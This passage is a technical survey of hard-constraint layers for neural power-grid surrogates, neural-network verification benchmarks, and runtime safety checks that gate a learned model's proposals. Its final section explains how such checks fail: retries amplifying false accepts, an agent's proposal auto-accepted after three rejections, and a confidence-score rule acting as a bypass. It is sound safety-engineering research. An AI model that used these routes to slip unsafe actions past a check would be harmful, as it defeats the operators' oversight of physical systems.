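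In the three-bus grid, if the network predicts 123 MW for generator 1, the layer assigns the remaining 27 MW to generator 2, and line 1-3 is overloaded by 1 MW. Each correction step changes generator 1's output in the direction that reduces the squared overload, by an amount proportional to a step size the designer chooses. With a step size of 1, the overload shrinks by two ninths per step and is 0.08 MW after ten steps. With a step size above 9, each step overshoots by more than the previous one, and the overload grows.

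This sensitivity has limited DC3 in practice. In *FSNet*, Nguyen and Donti (2025) report that steps that were too small barely reduced the violations on one class of problems, while larger steps made the correction diverge. On the large problems in Grontas and colleagues' test, DC3 diverged during training with its default settings and still had large violations after tuning. However, it took 1.6 milliseconds per problem, which was faster than Πnet.

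On an AC grid, completing the outputs so that they satisfy the equality constraints means solving the power flow equations inside the network. Training then requires the gradient of that solution, which takes a lot of computation to find exactly. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* therefore tracks gradients through only the last one or few iterations of the power flow solver. It proves that the resulting gradient points in broadly the right direction if the solver has nearly converged. The solver balances the power, but meeting the operating limits still depends on penalties that the method adjusts during training.

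### Minimising the violation

Nguyen and Donti's FSNet treats equalities and inequalities together. Starting from the raw output, it minimises the total squared violation

φ(y) = ‖g(x,y)‖² + ‖max(0, h(x,y))‖²

where g contains the equalities and h the inequalities, as in the first section. This problem has no constraints of its own, so standard methods can solve it quickly. The solution may be far from the raw output, so the training loss also penalises the distance between the two.

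The convergence proof assumes that the gradient of φ does not change too abruptly and that φ satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. The PL condition requires the slope to be steep wherever the violation is above its minimum, so the search cannot get stuck there. Under these assumptions, each step of gradient descent removes at least a fixed share of the avoidable violation, and the output approaches feasibility if any feasible output exists. Nguyen and Donti report good results even on problems that do not meet these assumptions.

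The table shows their results for 2,000 convex quadratic problems with 100 variables. OSQP is a conventional solver for such problems. Each violation figure is a sum over all constraints of one type.

| Method | Mean equality violation | Mean inequality violation | Time in a batch | Time one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSQP | Below 10⁻¹² | Below 10⁻¹² | 3.8 s | 140 s |
| FSNet | 0.00013 | 0.0000016 | 0.12 s | 180 s |
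| DC3 | Below 10⁻¹² | 0.13 | 0.06 s | 53 s |
| Network with a penalty | 0.22 | 0.023 | 0.04 s | 1.6 s |

FSNet was about 30 times as fast as OSQP on the whole batch but slower when both solved one problem at a time. Its advantage on these problems therefore depends on solving many cases at once on a graphics processor. On non-convex problems, FSNet was faster than IPOPT in both settings.

For one class of non-convex problems, FSNet's solutions also had objective values 0.7% lower than IPOPT's on average. Constraint violations were only about 0.0001, so the lower values here probably reflect better local solutions rather than broken constraints.

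*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that looks for the closest feasible output instead. The layer uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which require the difference between the raw output and the closest feasible one to be a weighted sum of the rows of J for the binding constraints. In the three-bus grid, the difference between (123, 27) and (120, 30) is (3, −3), which equals −9 times the balance row (1, 1) plus 18 times the line row (2/3, 1/3). The weight of an inequality must also not be negative, and the line's weight of 18 satisfies this.

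The layer uses Newton's method, a fast iterative technique for systems of equations, to solve these conditions together with the constraints. Any solution is feasible because the constraints are part of the system. For non-convex constraints, however, the solution may not be the closest feasible output, and Newton's method may need a good starting point. Iftakher and colleagues therefore sometimes train the network alone until its predictions are reasonably accurate before adding the layer.

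### HardNet++ and its screened version

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extend the *HardNet* formula to nonlinear constraints. Since the rates in J now change with the output, the layer recomputes them and repeats the step many times:

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r

Here I is the identity matrix and ε is a positive number that damps the step. With damping, the formula works even if there are more constraints than outputs. Damping also lets the values of satisfied constraints change slightly. Otherwise, the output can get stuck before it reaches a feasible set with curved boundaries.

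Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks exponentially under four conditions. Let V = ½‖r‖² be the total violation.

1. The gradient of V changes at most L times as fast as the output.
2. V satisfies the PL condition with a constant μ, so that ½‖∇V‖² is at least μ times the avoidable violation.
3. The constrained quantities change at most G times as fast as the output.
4. The damping ε is greater than L/2.

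If a feasible output exists, the violation after k steps is then at most

V(y_k) ≤ (1 − 2μγ)ᵏ V(y₀)

where γ is the smaller of 1/ε − L/(2ε²) and the same expression with ε + G² in place of ε.

The method includes the rows of satisfied constraints in J, which discourages steps that would break them but also slows the correction. In the three-bus grid, J has four rows if it includes both generators' ranges. With ε = 0.1, the layer then needs 111 steps to reduce the overload from 1 MW to below 0.01 MW. Both generators are well within their ranges, so a designer could leave out their rows, and 12 steps would be enough. (This damping is too weak for the theorem, whose conditions are sufficient but not necessary.)

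In November 2026, Goertzen and colleagues published a version of HardNet++ that leaves out such rows automatically. The fast 118-bus surrogate described in the first section uses this method. At each step, the layer drops the row of every line loaded below a threshold percentage of its rating. It always keeps the rows for power balance, generators and voltages. Of the 835 constraints, 372 are line-flow rows, and with the threshold at 80%, the layer kept an average of 21.5 of them.

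| Method | Steps | Flow rows kept | Mean cost gap | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet++ | 500 | 372 | 0.20% | 34.4 ms |
| HardNet++ | 100 | 372 | −2.94% | 7.5 ms |
| Screened HardNet++ | 100 | 21.5 | 0.18% | 6.1 ms |
| IPOPT | – | – | 0% | 11,400 ms |

Screening made each step only about a fifth cheaper. Most of the saving came from needing 100 steps instead of 500. (As before, the networks' times are for a batch and IPOPT's for single cases.)

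The unscreened version with 100 steps was cheaper than IPOPT in all 200 test cases, because its outputs were still infeasible.

Dropping too many rows is also harmful. A version that used only violated constraints had a mean cost gap of 2.1% after 500 steps. Goertzen and colleagues explain that cheap generators often run close to their maximum. A correction that ignores those limits can shift production from cheap generators to expensive ones.

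The proof also covers the screened version, but Goertzen and colleagues note that the proof's assumptions do not directly cover AC-OPF when the raw outputs can take any value. The evidence for power grids is therefore experimental and comes from one grid and 200 cases.

Screening can make the corrected dispatch for a given load depend on which other loads are in the batch. To process a batch efficiently, the layer keeps a row for all cases if any one of them needs it. This matters for safety because an engineer who reruns a single case to investigate a fault may get a different answer. The difference is small if the raw output is close to the target and zero if the two are equal. A designer can avoid the problem by choosing the rows for each case separately, but this is somewhat slower.

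### What "hard" means after a fixed number of steps

Researchers call the constraints in such layers "hard", in contrast to the soft constraints that penalties impose. But most of these layers are iterative and have to stop at some point. The constraints that hold at that point differ between methods:

| Method | Holds when the layer stops | Holds only in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| *HardNet*, for independent linear constraints | All constraints | – |
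| Bisection from a valid interior point | All constraints | – |
| Πnet | Equalities | Inequalities |
| DC3 | Equalities, if the completion succeeds | Inequalities, if the correction converges |
| FSNet and HardNet++ | – | All constraints |

On the 118-bus grid, the 500-step HardNet++ violated equality constraints by at most 0.0022 and inequality constraints by at most 0.026. If these figures use the customary base of 100 MVA, the power at the worst bus was off by about 0.2 MW, and the largest inequality violation was 2.6 MVA if the limit was on power or 2.6% of nominal if it was on voltage. The average violations were much smaller, and the screened version had similar violations. An error of 0.2 MW would hardly matter on a real grid, but a violation of 2.6 MVA on a small line might, and it could fail a constraint check with the tolerances discussed earlier.

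Goertzen and colleagues also tested HardNet++ on a simulated wheeled robot that plans ten steps ahead around an oval obstacle. After 500 correction steps, none of 100 plans cut into the 2.8-unit-long obstacle by more than 0.004 units. But the plans violated the equations of motion by up to 0.058, so the robot could not follow them exactly and might cut further into the obstacle than planned. DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly but cut into the obstacle by up to 0.05 units. Its plans were on average 14% worse than the optimum, compared with 1.4% for HardNet++.

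A designer can reduce the remaining violations by running more correction steps or by setting the layer's limits slightly below the real ones. Neither guarantees a feasible output if the method's assumptions fail, so it is still worth checking the constraints after the layer. The check takes little time compared with hundreds of correction steps.

### Loads that no dispatch can serve

A constraint layer cannot return a feasible output if none exists. In the three-bus grid, none exists when the load exceeds 185 MW. At 190 MW, the operator would have to disconnect at least 5 MW of load and run the generators at 85 MW and 100 MW.

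FSNet and HardNet++ would instead approach the dispatch with the smallest total squared violation, which is about (87.9, 100.7). This dispatch leaves 1.4 MW of load unserved, overloads line 1-3 by 2.1 MW and exceeds generator 2's maximum by 0.7 MW. These violations are small enough to look like ordinary numerical errors, but more correction steps would not remove them.

Πnet assumes that the feasible set is never empty. If it were empty, Πnet's output would still balance, because it always satisfies the equalities, but it would break at least one limit. Zhu and colleagues' method reveals the problem earlier, because no valid rule for interior points exists if the stated range of loads includes one that the grid cannot serve. For the other methods, designers can make disconnected load one of the network's outputs, with a large penalty, so that a feasible output exists for every load.

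### Training through the layer

Engineers can attach a constraint layer to a finished network, but the results are usually better if they train the two together. Nguyen and Donti measured the difference by ignoring the correction when they computed the gradients. The outputs were just as feasible, but on three classes of convex problems they were on average 14%, 37% and 181% worse than the optimum. Tracking the gradient through the first ten correction steps reduced these gaps to between 0.015% and 0.14%, but training took 16% to 41% longer.

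However, some layers weaken the gradient. Suppose engineers want a model to learn a cautious dispatch that keeps generator 1 at 110 MW when the load is 150 MW. If the raw output is 123 MW, projection changes it to 120 MW. It would do the same to 122 or 130 MW, so a small change in the raw output does not affect the error. The gradient is therefore zero, and the network learns nothing from this case.

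Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, propose a layer for convex sets that avoids this. Like the bisection method, it draws a line from an interior point u₀ towards the raw output u. Let q be the point where the line leaves the feasible set, or u itself if u is feasible. The layer returns

u₀ + w(q − u₀)

where the weight w rises towards 1 as u moves away from u₀, but never reaches it. Different raw outputs therefore always give different results.

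In the example, let u₀ be 85 MW and let t be the distance between u₀ and u. A possible weight is (t² + 35²)/(t² + 2 × 35²), where 35 MW is the distance from u₀ to the limit. A raw output of 123 MW then becomes 109.0 MW, and 130 MW becomes 110.4 MW, so the network can learn to produce 110 MW.

The layer can approach a limit but never reach it, while the optimal dispatch usually lies exactly on one. To bring generator 1 to 119.9 MW, the network would have to produce a raw output of about 738 MW. Running the generator at 119.9 MW costs only $2 an hour more than the optimum and is strictly feasible without any tolerance. But the gradient is very small at that raw output, so the network may take a long time to learn the last few megawatts.

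Schneider and Kuhn define the layer for a fixed feasible set. In a power grid, the feasible set changes with the load, so the interior point would have to change too, for instance by a rule like the one from Zhu and colleagues.

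## Can a network be proved to respect its limits before it is used?

Safety filters and constraint layers correct outputs one at a time while the system runs. Engineers can also try to prove in advance that a finished network never needs correcting. Neural-network verification computes proven bounds on a trained network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, such as every load between 100 and 170 MW. For a network f, a region X and an inequality constraint h, the quantity of interest is the largest violation

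ν = max over x in X of max(0, h(x, f(x)))

If ν is zero, the network respects the limit for every input in the region. Testing can only show that ν is at least the worst violation found so far. A verifier computes an upper bound on ν.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with two of them is

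y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and y must not exceed 0.6. Only one of the two terms can be positive at a time, so y equals the distance between x and 0.5, which is at most 0.5. The network respects its limit, but a verifier has to establish this by calculation.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic. The sum x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5. The second neuron's output has the same range, so y ≤ 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y stays within the limit of 0.6. It adds the first neuron's largest output, at x = 1, to the second's, at x = 0, although x cannot have both values at once.

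Splitting the input range at 0.5 proves the limit. Below 0.5, the first neuron outputs zero and the second at most 0.5. Above 0.5, the second outputs zero and the first at most 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5 in both halves. Branch and bound automates this process. If the bounds for a region are too loose, the verifier splits the region and computes new bounds for each part, until it has proved the limit for every part or found an input that breaks it. Many verifiers split on whether a neuron's sum is positive or negative. Each neuron whose sum could be either may double the number of parts, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

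A verifier needs fewer splits when its bounds are tighter. Linear relaxation tightens them by enclosing each neuron's output between straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.25. In terms of x, this line is 0.5x for the first neuron and 0.5 − 0.5x for the second. Adding the two cancels x and proves that y ≤ 0.5 without any split. Linear bounds are rarely this tight for larger networks, so the leading tools combine them with splitting.

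A verifier can also encode the network exactly as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the neuron's output v satisfies

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ ub, v ≤ z − l(1 − b)

where b is 0 or 1. Setting b = 1 forces v = z, and b = 0 forces v = 0. A solver that maximises y under these conditions returns exactly 0.5.

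A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete. For ReLU networks, branch and bound and mixed-integer programming can be both sound and complete, but either method may run out of time.

The cheapest dispatch for the three-bus grid has the same shape as this example. Up to a load of 135 MW, generator 1 serves the whole load. Above that, the rating of line 1-3 forces its output down by 1 MW for each additional megawatt of load. A two-neuron surrogate can therefore be exactly optimal:

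g1 = 135 − ReLU(L − 135) − ReLU(135 − L)

Generator 2 supplies the rest, and line 1-3 carries (L + g1)/3. For loads from 100 to 170 MW, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 101.7 MW on this flow, because it combines the highest load with the highest g1. Splitting the load range at 135 MW and using linear bounds lowers the upper bound to 90 MW, which proves that the surrogate never overloads the line at these loads.

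### From ACAS Xu to current verifiers

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, along with ten properties to check on the networks of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. The 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 neurons, take five measurements of an encounter between two aircraft and recommend a turn. Verifying one property took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished.

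These networks are now a standard test in an annual competition. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, three of the seven tools settled all 186 cases with a time limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Verifying ACAS Xu is even a worked example in a commercial software manual, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. The tool in its title won the 2025 competition with a combination of linear bounds and branch and bound. The table gives its results on five benchmarks:

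| Networks | Parameters | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| AC-OPF surrogates | 4,000 to 680,000 | 63 of 69 |
| Learned safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. Some of the VGG-16 cases change only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The transformers are far smaller, but they contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases. These results are from July 2025, and tools may have improved since then. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) announced the next competition for July 2026.

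The AC-OPF result, 63 of 69, is less reassuring than it looks because the cases cover only small changes around a load known to have a feasible dispatch, and they test only whether the violation stays below a chosen threshold. A proof therefore shows that violations are small near one operating point, but not that the surrogate is feasible for every load.

In 2020, Venzke and colleagues encoded surrogates for optimal power flow as mixed-integer programs and computed the worst limit violation for any load in a given range. This measured the violations but did not reduce them. A later method included such programs in training, but solving them at every step was too slow for large networks.

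### Training against the worst case

Linear bounds are fast enough to compute during training, and a training algorithm can use their gradient to reduce them. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used them to train AC-OPF surrogates for grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. For each generator, bus and line, their method computes an upper bound on the violation across all loads in the permitted range. It adds the average of these bounds to the training loss, whereas an ordinary penalty covers only the training cases.

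The comparison covers two designs for the learned network. The power network predicts the active power and voltage magnitude of each generator, and a conventional power flow solver calculates the rest. The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give the currents, line flows and generator outputs.

| | Power network | Voltage network |
|---|---|---|
| Power balance | Exact, if the solver converges | Approximate |
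| Speed relative to a conventional AC-OPF solver | 40 to 140 times | 6,780 to 60,397 times |
| Limits that the verifier can bound | Active power and voltage of generators | Voltages, line flows, and active and reactive power of generators |

The verifier cannot pass its bounds through the iterative power flow solver, so it can bound only what a power network predicts directly.

Each network had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons and learned from 40,000 solved cases, with loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. For the voltage networks, Giraud and colleagues added the bounds on voltages and currents after 50 passes through the training data, and those on generators after 300. Power is the product of voltage and current, so bounds on power are useful only once the bounds on voltage and current are tight.

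After training, they verified the networks with α,β-CROWN. The tool answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the violation can exceed 2 per unit, so they narrowed down the worst case by binary search. If time ran out after 100 or 300 seconds, depending on the grid, they kept the lowest bound proved so far. The table shows the results in per unit for the voltage networks, first with ordinary training and then with worst-case training. The "observed" column gives the largest violation in 5,000 test cases.

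| Buses | Generator active power, proven bound | Generator active power, observed | Line flow, proven bound | Voltage, proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 10.96 → 0 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
| 118 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.21 → 1.48 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 3.80 → 3.70 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

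On the 57-bus grid, this proves that no load in the range leads to a predicted line overload. For the power networks, the bound on generators' active power also fell, by 45% to 89%, and on the 118-bus grid the bound on generator voltage fell to zero. (The paper's text gives the smallest reduction in the active power bound as 55%, but its figures imply 45%.) All sixteen networks, with either kind of training, had a cost optimality of at least 95.8%.

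The large reductions exaggerate the gain in safety. On the usual scale, 3,820 per unit is 382,000 MW, while the nominal load of the 793-bus grid is 13,218 MW. Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures largely to loose bounds and the time limit. Worst-case training made the networks much easier to analyse, but the largest generator violation seen in tests hardly changed on the two larger grids and rose on the two smaller ones. For the 793-bus grid, the true worst case after training is between 76 and 466 MW.

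The remaining voltage bound of 0.35 per unit is also several times the deviation grids typically allow. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge the bound may have to fall further. They are less worried about generators, because an operator can clip a generator's output to its range but cannot directly set voltages and line flows across the grid. Clipping can still leave load unserved, as it did in the three-bus grid.

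Verifying a narrower range of loads lowered the bounds, and nearly all of those for the power networks approached zero. The bounds for the voltage networks stayed large even for very small ranges, which suggests that much of the remaining violation comes from how the verifier bounds products of voltage and current.

The proven limits do not include power balance at buses without generators, so a line flow covered by the proof may belong to a state that the grid cannot reach. Worst-case training worsened this balance on the 793-bus grid. The share of demand that the voltage network matched at individual loads fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. Worst-case training also increased this network's training time from 20 hours to 28, but added hardly any time for the power networks.

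### Searching for inputs that fail

A proven bound on a network's error can be high because the network is unsafe or because the bound is loose. Finding an actual failure shows that the network is unsafe. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) searched for failures in CANOS-PF, a network with about 7.5 million parameters that predicts the power flow on a 14-bus grid from given loads and generator settings. Parker put the network and the AC equations into one optimisation problem and used IPOPT to find generator settings for which the network's predictions differed most from the solution to the equations. The errors reached 3.4 per unit in reactive power and 0.08 per unit in voltage.

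A second search looked for the smallest change to a training case that would make the network miss a violation. A case counted if the network predicted a voltage of at least 0.94 per unit, the lower limit, while the true voltage was at most 0.90. IPOPT found such a case in 65 of 90 attempts, usually by changing only a few generator settings. In one case, it changed only a single generator's voltage, by 0.04 per unit.

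The 25 unsuccessful attempts do not show that the network is safe there, because IPOPT searches locally and can miss failures. Parker also kept the loads fixed, so a wider search would probably find larger errors. Ordinary outages led to larger power-balance errors on average than the deliberately chosen inputs did. The test set included grids with one or two failed components, which were absent from the training data, and its average error was more than twice as large.

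### Making the proof part of training

Worst-case training lowers the bounds but may leave them above zero. The method in *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) returns a network only after proving that the network satisfies the constraint. It trains every layer except the last by ordinary gradient descent, then uses interval arithmetic to bound the values that can reach the last layer. A solver searches for last-layer weights that satisfy the constraint for all values within those bounds and fit the training data as well as possible.

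In one test, networks predicted five kinds of household spending, whose total had to stay below the household's income. A network trained with a penalty for violations satisfied its constraints in 93.5% of test cases, but for 97% of households a small change to the input produced a violation. DeepSaDe, a training method that guarantees the constraints are met, had no violations, but its mean squared error was 38.4 instead of 30.5, and training took 28 hours instead of four minutes. Across all five tasks, training with DeepSaDe took 10 to 500 times as long as training without the guarantee.

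The method in *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) makes the proof easier by changing the network. It clips the values that enter the last layer to a range computed by a much simpler function, so the proof has to consider only this function and the last layer, however complicated the rest of the network is. If the check finds a counterexample, the training algorithm adjusts the last layer. Every network in the experiments was eventually proved to respect its limits, usually with slightly lower accuracy. These networks took about twice as long to run as an ordinary network, while correcting each output with a solver took up to about 8,000 times as long on the hardest classification tasks.

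Both methods can reject a network that already respects its limit. In the example with two neurons, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5. If the method treats them as independent, it must allow for y = 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.6, and therefore change the last layer. Reducing both weights from 1 to 0.6 would satisfy the check, but the largest output would then be only 0.3. SMLE can reduce this loss by letting the range depend on the input. Neither paper tested a control system, so it is unclear how much performance a controller would lose.

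### From one output to the closed loop

Each command from a controller changes the next measurement, so bounding a single output is not enough. Closed-loop verification starts with a set of possible states, bounds the commands the network could give, and computes every state the plant could reach by the next cycle. It then repeats the calculation from those states.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks for tools that try to prove a network respects its limits. In one, a network controls a car that follows another at about 30 m/s, with an initial gap of 79 to 100 m. The car in front suddenly slows down, and the tool has to prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for 5 seconds. The network acts every 0.1 s, so the tool has to pass its bounds through the network 50 times.

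The bounds tend to loosen with every cycle. Suppose a controller corrects half of any error in the gap in each cycle. An error of at most 1 m then shrinks to less than 1 mm after ten cycles. Interval arithmetic does not account for how the correction depends on the error, so it adds a correction of up to 0.5 m in either direction to an error of up to 1 m in either direction, giving a bound of 1.5 m. The bound grows by half in each cycle and reaches 58 m after ten.

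Better tools keep track of how the command depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools in the comparison, combines linear bounds on the network with polynomial bounds on the plant's motion. But the exact set of reachable states soon becomes too complicated to store, so a tool encloses it in a simpler shape that can include unreachable states, and carries this excess into the next cycle. Splitting the initial set reduces the excess but gives the tool more sets to track. Some systems also create more sets as they run. In an aircraft benchmark, networks issue one of nine climb or descent advisories every second, and if the possible states could lead to two different advisories, the tool has to track both outcomes.

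A proof that covers 5 seconds doesn't guarantee safety after that. To remove the time limit, the verifier has to show that the system can never leave a safe set, as with the recoverable set of a verified monitor. The learned safety certificates in the 2025 competition are networks that describe such a set. For each one, the tool had to prove that all states in the set meet the constraints and that the system stays in the set from one step to the next. α,β-CROWN proved six certificates and refuted the other six. The same approach could be used to prove a learned barrier function valid, but the systems in these tests had only two to six state variables, far fewer than a humanoid robot.

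### Conditions on the proof

The proof covers only the chosen input region. The two-neuron surrogate for the three-bus grid is safe for loads from 100 to 170 MW. At 190 MW, it would run generator 1 at 80 MW and leave 110 MW to generator 2, which can produce only 100 MW. The system therefore needs a runtime check that the input is still inside the region. A large region can include unrealistic inputs, such as one load at 60% of nominal while all its neighbours are at 100%, and the worst case may be one of these. For cameras, engineers can barely describe a useful region, and one competition benchmark covers movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

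The proof also relies on a model of the plant. If hot weather reduces the rating of line 1-3 to 72 MW, a proof for 90 MW no longer shows that the line stays within its limit. A competition benchmark on the stability of a flying quadrotor replaces the aircraft's equations of motion with a small neural network, so a proof applies to that approximation. One of the closed-loop tools, immrax, assumes that the controller adjusts its command continuously, but the controllers in most of the benchmarks hold each command for a fixed time. The braking car example showed that this difference can matter.

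Numerical precision can change the verdict when an output lies close to its limit. The two-neuron surrogate puts exactly 90 MW on line 1-3 for every load above 135 MW, so a rounding error could count as an overload. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a limit on one computer but not on another. Their competition included 50 cases built to contain a hidden counterexample, and two tools wrongly reported proofs for 30 of them. The organisers counted all 30 false proofs as errors when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, but as correct when they required counterexamples to break the limit exactly on their own hardware. The winning tool made no such mistakes, but its own team had designed these cases. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

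Finally, a proof applies only to one set of weights. If retraining changed the weight of the surrogate's first neuron from 1 to 0.9, generator 1 would produce 103.5 MW at a load of 170 MW, and line 1-3 would carry 91.2 MW. Goyal and colleagues note that a single training step on the earlier layers can invalidate DeepSaDe's guarantee, so their method keeps the version from before that step. An operator who retrains a surrogate every week would have to verify it every week, and the verifier might run out of time before proving that a safe new version is safe.

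## Does the guarantee hold whatever model sits behind the check?

An operator who retrains a surrogate every week could skip the weekly verification if the safety argument depended only on a fixed runtime check. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives an example from Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. GPT-4 proposes plans, and a symbolic validator approves a plan only if it follows the puzzle's rules and reaches the goal. The robot executes only approved plans, so a worse model would cause more rejections, but the robot would still never execute an invalid plan.

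This validator can decide every case exactly, but checks on physical systems often rely on noisy measurements or learned estimates, so they sometimes accept an unsafe action. Wan and colleagues worked out when a guarantee can still hold for any model behind such a check, and found that a low error rate for each proposal is not enough.

### Trying again after a rejection

Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If the learned model makes only one proposal before the fallback takes over, the chance of using an unsafe proposal is at most 5% per decision. But many planners try again after a rejection, or generate several proposals and use one that passes. If all k proposals are unsafe and the check's errors are independent, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

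| Unsafe proposals | Independent errors | Errors that never coincide | Same error for every proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 5% |

Errors are independent if, for example, the safety of each action depends on a different quantity and each sensor has its own noise. If a single faulty measurement determines every verdict, retrying adds no risk. None of these cases requires an adversarial model.

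In practice, some proposals are safe. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this situation for AI systems that generate several answers and submit one that passes a check. Let p be the share of proposals that are safe, τ the share of safe proposals that the check accepts, and f the share of unsafe ones that it accepts. An accepted proposal is then safe with probability

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

If a check accepts a fraction τ = 0.9 of safe proposals and f = 0.05 of unsafe ones, the probability that an accepted proposal is safe is 95% when half of the model's proposals are safe, but only 15% when 1% of them are. An operator therefore could not swap one such model for the other without redoing the safety argument, even if the check stayed the same.

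*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this effect in mathematical reasoning. The more attempts a language model needed before an automatic check accepted an answer, the more often human experts judged the accepted answer wrong. A long run of rejections is therefore a reason to distrust the proposal that finally passes.

### Certifying a set of actions

The remedy is to bound the error for all actions at once. Before looking at any proposal, the check computes a set of acceptable actions, and it then accepts only proposals from that set. If the set contains no unsafe action, retrying cannot produce one. If it does contain one, an adversarial model could find and propose it. The worst-case probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal is therefore exactly the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. Wan and colleagues prove this even for a model that knows the true state of the plant,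 the sensor errors and the set itself. (An unsafe action here is one that is not viable, so it may not lead to an accident.)

In the three-bus grid, suppose a meter reads a load of 150 MW, and the true load is within 5 MW of the reading with 99% probability. The operator sets generator 1, and generator 2 follows the load. At 155 MW, generator 1 must produce between 55 and 115 MW to keep line 1-3 and generator 2 within their limits. This range is also safe at every load down to 145 MW, so the check accepts any setting in it. The risk of an overload then stays at or below 1%, however many settings a model proposes. This margin costs $100 an hour because generator 1 can no longer run at 120 MW.

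A fixed rule such as "between 55 and 115 MW" defines the set of allowed actions, so the check does not have to list them. Simplex monitors and barrier filters already work this way, provided that they have the full state and their model is correct. A neural network that scores dispatches one at a time also defines a set, made up of every dispatch it would accept. But its error rate on individual dispatches does not show how likely that set is to contain an unsafe one.

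Over a whole period of operation, the probability of any violation is at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the true state ever leaves the range of possible states used in the check. εₜ is the probability that the computation at step t accepts an action that is unsafe for some state in that range. η is the probability that the safety argument made at design time fails, for instance because the fallback does not work as certified. If the check uses a deterministic rule, every εₜ can be zero, which leaves Γ + η. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the state.

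None of these terms depends on the learned model, so an operator could replace the model even during a run. A worse model would make more proposals outside the set, so the fallback would take over more often.

The range must cover all the uncertain quantities together. If a check uses 13 independent measurements, each with a 95% interval, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time. To raise this to 95% when errors are normally distributed, each interval must extend 2.89 standard deviations on either side instead of 1.96.

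### What the bound assumes

The learned model must have no way to reach the actuators without passing the check. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) describes a system that automatically accepted a language-model agent's proposal after three rejections, so an unsafe proposal could go through even though the verifier had correctly rejected the earlier ones. Retrying also helped little, because the agent was stuck. In the 28 episodes with three consecutive rejections, the verifier gave the same reason each time.

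A rule inside the check can also act as a bypass. If the check skips its calculation whenever the model outputs a high confidence score, a model that always outputs a high score is never checked. But the check can safely use the model's suggestions to narrow the certified set, since removing actions from the set cannot make the set less safe.

The bound also requires a certified fallback and a valid plant model. The check and the fallback usually rely on the same plant model, so one error can undermine both, as the wet road did in the braking example. If the plant model was already wrong, replacing the learned model does not improve the check's protection.

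Wan and colleagues limit their result to systems with a single check between the learned model and the actuators. With several checks on separate channels, the information one check needs can depend on the decisions of the others, and the probabilities would have to be worked out again.

### States that look alike

Even a well-designed check may lack the information it needs. Suppose the learned controller in the braking example outputs a command to hold the car's speed for one cycle. This is safe on a dry road, but on a wet road the car has to start braking at once.

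If the car's sensors give the same readings on both roads, any check will accept the request equally often on both. A check that accepts it on 95% of dry roads also accepts it on 95% of wet roads. Wan and colleagues express this limit as

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

For the car, ᾱ is the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action when the road is wet, and β is the probability that the check does not allow the car to hold its speed when the road is dry. δ measures how well the available information distinguishes a wet road from a dry one. It is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event the check could observe, so it is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the information always distinguishes them.

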